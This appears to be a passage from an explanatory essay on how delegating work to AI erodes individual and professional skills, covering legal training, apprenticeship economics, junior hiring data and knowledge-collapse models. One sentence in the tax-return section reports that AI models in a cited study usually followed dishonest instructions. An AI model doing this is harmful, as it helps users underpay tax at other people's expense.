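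Losing the skill of writing funeral speeches would hardly matter, because most people give very few. The reason to write one's own is that mourners expect to hear what the speaker remembers and feels about the person who died. A substitute can't supply this, just as it can't supply a conscience. This objection applies to hired ghostwriters as well as AI, although public disapproval of AI-written personal messages suggests that people may judge AI more harshly.

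Help with the wording is different from help with the content. A daughter who is too upset to write could tell a friend or a chatbot what she wants to say and then correct the draft. A friend who knew her father could also add a memory of him, but a chatbot would have to make one up, and the family may notice.

A tax return is the easiest of the three to delegate. Few people would say that leaving the arithmetic to an accountant, who has chosen the work and is paid for it, is a failure of self-development. An AI would do just as well if it were equally accurate. Taxpayers should still understand enough to notice if a second job is missing from the form, because other people bear the cost when someone underpays.

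Taxpayers should decide for themselves to declare all their income, since that takes honesty and no accounting skill. A taxpayer who is tempted to leave some out may have to explain the omission to an accountant, who may refuse to help. The AI models that Köbis and colleagues tested usually followed dishonest instructions.

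## Who keeps the skill when a whole profession delegates

An accountant who prepares someone else's tax return gets the practice that the taxpayer misses. If an AI prepares the return, nobody gets that practice. So even if people lose as much skill by delegating to an AI as by delegating to a colleague, the effect on a profession could be very different. A skill that moves from one person to another still exists, as when a ministry's designers leave for a consultancy.

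### One office over a career

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a law office needs 100 research memos a year. Its senior lawyer writes ten, delegates and checks the other 90, and retires after 20 years. A beginner has to write 300 memos to become good enough to take over.

In the earlier model of practice and forgetting, someone who does a tenth of the work and checks the rest settles at a skill level of 0.75. This senior lawyer settles at that level whether juniors or an AI write the other memos. But the 1,800 memos the senior delegates over 20 years are enough practice to train six people.

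| Time | Skilled lawyers if juniors write the memos | Skilled lawyers if an AI writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After 10 years | 4 | 1 |
| After 20 years, once the senior has retired | 6 | 0 |

The office needs only one successor, though, and training that person takes a sixth of the delegated memos. It could leave the memos to an AI for more than 16 years, then give all 90 a year to a junior for the last three years and four months. The wives in Hsu's study similarly learned about money as widowhood approached. The office can use AI and still have a lawyer, but it now has to decide to train one, whereas it used to train people because somebody had to write the memos.

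The office could also train nobody and hire a lawyer who had learned elsewhere. This would work for one office, but not if every office did the same.

### Who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms might all leave training to others, because a firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the money when a rival hires the trainee. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that junior work lets firms recover the cost of training before the trainee leaves. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The economist Luis Rayo described the bargain to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a master training an apprentice who, in return, accepts less pay than their work is worth.

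A junior lawyer who bills five hours for a memo at $500 an hour earns the firm $2,500. Few clients will pay that for a junior to practise if an AI can write the memo for a few dollars. Training was already expensive. *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (Slaw, 2026) reports a calculation that one law firm's student recruitment programme cost nearly $500,000 a year before the students did any billable work.

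Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, calculate that apprenticeships would survive if a fully trained worker with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times what the AI produces alone. Above that ratio, training apprentices is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if an AI alone produces work worth $100,000 a year and a trained lawyer with the AI produces $300,000, the ratio is 3 and apprenticeships are safe. If a better AI raises these figures to $150,000 and $350,000, the ratio falls to 2.3 and apprenticeships are at risk, even though the trained lawyer has become more productive.

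### Trainees who get less practice

The researcher Matt Beane saw trainee surgeons get less practice when operations were done with robots. An open operation needs several people, so trainees help and gradually take on more of the work. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control all the instruments from a console and needs a trainee much less. In two years of fieldwork published in 2019, he found that the usual ways of learning worked well in open surgery but left most trainees without enough skill in robotic surgery. The minority who became competent often had to break the rules, for example by operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

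These robots were not AI, and the senior surgeons had not delegated the operation to them. The surgeons were getting more practice, while the trainees were getting less. A profession can therefore fail to train successors even when its experts lose no skill, and testing the experts would not reveal the problem. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites Beane's work as evidence that juniors' practical skills have deteriorated in finance as well as medicine. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Beane says that AI speeds up senior programmers but can harm younger ones, who benefit from working with experts.

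It is less clear whether AI is already causing never-skilling in medicine. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a May 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on the subject, led by Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. According to the article, there is no direct evidence from medical training, and its argument is based on theories of learning and studies in other fields, such as Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers.

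Some evidence suggests that AI can mislead trainees while they use it. *AI as Teammate* cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched whether they were right. This doesn't show that they failed to acquire a skill. To show that, researchers would have to follow trainees with and without AI through several years of training and then test them all unaided.

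The *Nature Medicine* article recommends that trainees first become competent without AI, then learn how far to trust it, and only then use it under supervision. *AI as Teammate* objects that a timetable for a whole year group ignores that a trainee may be ready to use AI for one task but not another. It cites a survey in which 85.5% of trainee doctors already used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it, including how far to trust it.

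### Fewer junior jobs

If AI is replacing junior work, firms should be hiring fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering millions of workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap among young people came from employers hiring fewer of them, rather than from young people leaving or losing their jobs.

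Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they are describing the divergence, not estimating AI's effect on it. Some of it began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions another explanation, that a general hiring slowdown may look like a loss of junior jobs. Workers leave the youngest group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks if firms stop hiring, even if those firms aren't avoiding younger workers.

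*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations. It counted a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the six quarters from early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not fall. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' adverts for juniors. This suggests that even juniors who get a job may be missing some of the practice that juniors used to get.

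The fall in junior hiring began soon after ChatGPT came out, which is surprisingly early for AI to have replaced much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If firms expected too much of AI, hiring could recover.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute most of the fall in juniors' share of new hires to remote work. Juniors are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. In records of 243 million new hires in four countries, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

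Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. It also kept widening until June 2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025. The gap is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. AI has probably reduced junior hiring somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much. An analysis from Brookings, a US think tank, goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

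Even if firms keep hiring, fewer people may also choose to learn a skill when they expect AI to do the work. But people who give up one subject may become good at another.

### Can a community run out of knowledge?

Ide models what happens if the supply of learners does shrink. In the model, novices accept low pay to work beside experts and pick up know-how that is hard to write down. Firms automate more junior work than is good for society, and each generation then learns less from the last. In a rough calculation, automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points. But Ide assumes that AI only replaces juniors, and leaves out any boost AI might give to innovation.

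Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a community can lose knowledge its members share. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Studying a difficult case teaches the doctor about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. But the doctor decides how hard to study with only the patient in mind, because one doctor's contribution to general knowledge is tiny. If an AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to study and so adds less to general knowledge.

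General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, *L* the amount that people's learning adds to it in one period, and *s* the speed at which the world changes. The next period's stock is

1 / (*s* + 1 / (*X* + *L*)).

As an illustration, suppose *s* is 0.1 and *X* is 5. The community then needs an *L* of 5 to keep its stock constant, since 1 / (0.1 + 1/10) = 5. If learning halved to 2.5 and stayed there, the stock would gradually fall by about a fifth, to about 3.9. The stock would collapse only if learning kept falling.

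In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, general knowledge can keep falling because people who have less of it gain less from studying a case. A doctor who knows little about a disease learns little from a careful examination, so she studies less, and the next generation of doctors inherits even less knowledge. This spiral can trap the community at zero general knowledge only if the effort people put into studying responds very strongly to its benefits, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the benefit of studying would cut effort by about 34%. Better AI still reduces general knowledge below that threshold, but it doesn't create the trap. Above the threshold, if the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever level the community started with.

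In the model, more accurate AI can eventually leave people worse off. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a possible policy of banning AI agents until shared knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy. A cap would deny patients better advice now to protect knowledge later, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the model's assumptions are right.

Several assumptions in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are doubtful. In the basic version, AI gives advice about individual cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point to AlphaFold, an AI whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. If AI adds enough knowledge of this kind, the shared stock can grow even while people study less. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension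 of the model, and there some general knowledge survives even in the collapsed state. But they still assume that AI can't fully replace what people contribute.

The model also makes advice about a specific case worthless to someone with no general knowledge. That seems too strong, since a patient who takes the right antibiotic can recover without knowing what bacteria are. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model is identical and gone before the next arrives, so there are no elders to pass on what they know. The office in the earlier example depended on generations overlapping.

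Nobody has measured how responsive effort is in the sense the model uses. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary by profession, because doctors and lawyers also study to keep their licences and avoid being sued. They cite evidence that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, where researchers can't see it. A better test would be to check whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn, as the model predicts. Until someone runs such tests, the model is a reason to monitor shared knowledge, but it is a poor basis for forecasting that this knowledge will collapse.

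### Cheaper skill for more people

The office that trained nobody still produced 100 memos a year. Clients pay for the memos, not the writer's skill, and cheap AI memos would also reach people who could never afford a lawyer. If an AI gave 1,000 tenants a year sound advice they would otherwise have gone without, that benefit could easily outweigh the loss of one lawyer's skill. A fair account of what society can do should include it.

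As the tutoring trials suggested, AI can also teach the juniors who remain. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) suggests that a new analyst with a good assistant could immediately get explanations and examples that used to take months to pick up. The AI in the call-centre study seems to have helped novices by spreading the best workers' methods. But someone has to develop those methods, and people no firm will hire may never get real cases to practise on.

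Some junior work may teach so little that losing it does no harm. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, describes the change as "training with the boring parts stripped out", but also warns that firms may remove the work that taught judgement without replacing it. It is unclear how much judgement a junior learns from reviewing their two-hundredth contract. Firms could investigate by giving some juniors half as many routine contracts, having them spend the saved time on harder cases with a senior, and testing all juniors after two years.

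### Work that a computer can check

People need less skill to trust a result if a computer can check it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a mathematician can rely on an AI's proof without being able to find it, or even follow it. Someone still has to read the formal statement to check that it says what was intended, and to judge whether the result is interesting. But even if fewer people learned to write long proofs, mathematicians could still use the checker to reject false ones.

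Software is harder to check. Programmers can run automatic tests, but these cover only the situations someone thought of. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds that AI generates code reliably but is weak at detecting faults. In one dataset on teams, the time spent reviewing code rose by 441%. The review also documents security failures in finished applications. Newer models may find more of the faults in their own code, but an AI reviewer that tends to miss the same faults as the code's author adds less protection than an independent one.

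Much professional work can't be checked quickly. A contract may look sound until a dispute five years later, and a patient may recover despite the wrong diagnosis. A company that follows an AI's strategy never finds out how the alternative would have gone. Researchers can measure an AI's record on past cases, but a new law or disease may make that record a poor guide. In these fields, checking depends on people who know the subject. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, consider this the main limit on good results from AI in law. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) warns that future lawyers may supervise AI without the judgement to know when it is wrong.

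### Outages and hidden errors

People notice an outage at once, and how much harm it does depends on how long the work can wait. The law office needs about two memos a week, so it could lose its AI for a day without much trouble. But suppose a hospital reads 200 scans a day with an AI, and a radiologist working unaided can read 50. Four radiologists could keep up during an outage, but one would leave 150 scans unread each day, and after three days 450 patients would be waiting. A second AI from another company would help, as long as it didn't depend on the same data centre.

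A hidden error can do more damage, particularly if a whole profession uses the same AI. Suppose 1,000 law offices each draft 100 leases a year. If juniors make a serious mistake in 3% of them, 3,000 leases are faulty, but in many different ways. An AI that makes such a mistake in only 1% produces 1,000 faulty leases. But if it misread a new law and put the same bad clause in every lease for a year before anyone noticed, all 100,000 would be faulty. If this happened more than about once in 50 years, the AI would produce more faulty leases on average than the juniors.

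Now suppose some lawyers can still draft leases well enough that they spot the bad clause after a month. It would then appear in about 8,300 leases instead of 100,000, and the AI would do better than the juniors on average unless it made such an error more than about once every four years. Human checkers therefore make relying on the AI much safer, even if they rarely find anything.

A profession could also use several independent AI systems, so that one error doesn't reach everyone. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about learning. In their model, specialised AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one area.

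Not every lawyer has to keep drafting leases for this to work. If lawyers in 20 of the 1,000 offices still drafted leases themselves and warned the rest about bad clauses, everyone would benefit. But those 20 offices would bear the cost, so each would be tempted to leave the job to the others, just as firms are tempted to leave training to their rivals. A professional body could pay them from its members' fees, or require lawyers to do some unaided work to renew their licences.

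A profession that waits for a serious error before training anyone may have to wait years for people who can fix it. According to The Next Web, Ford has been rehiring engineers to correct its AI systems' mistakes. Ford could do this because experienced engineers were still available.
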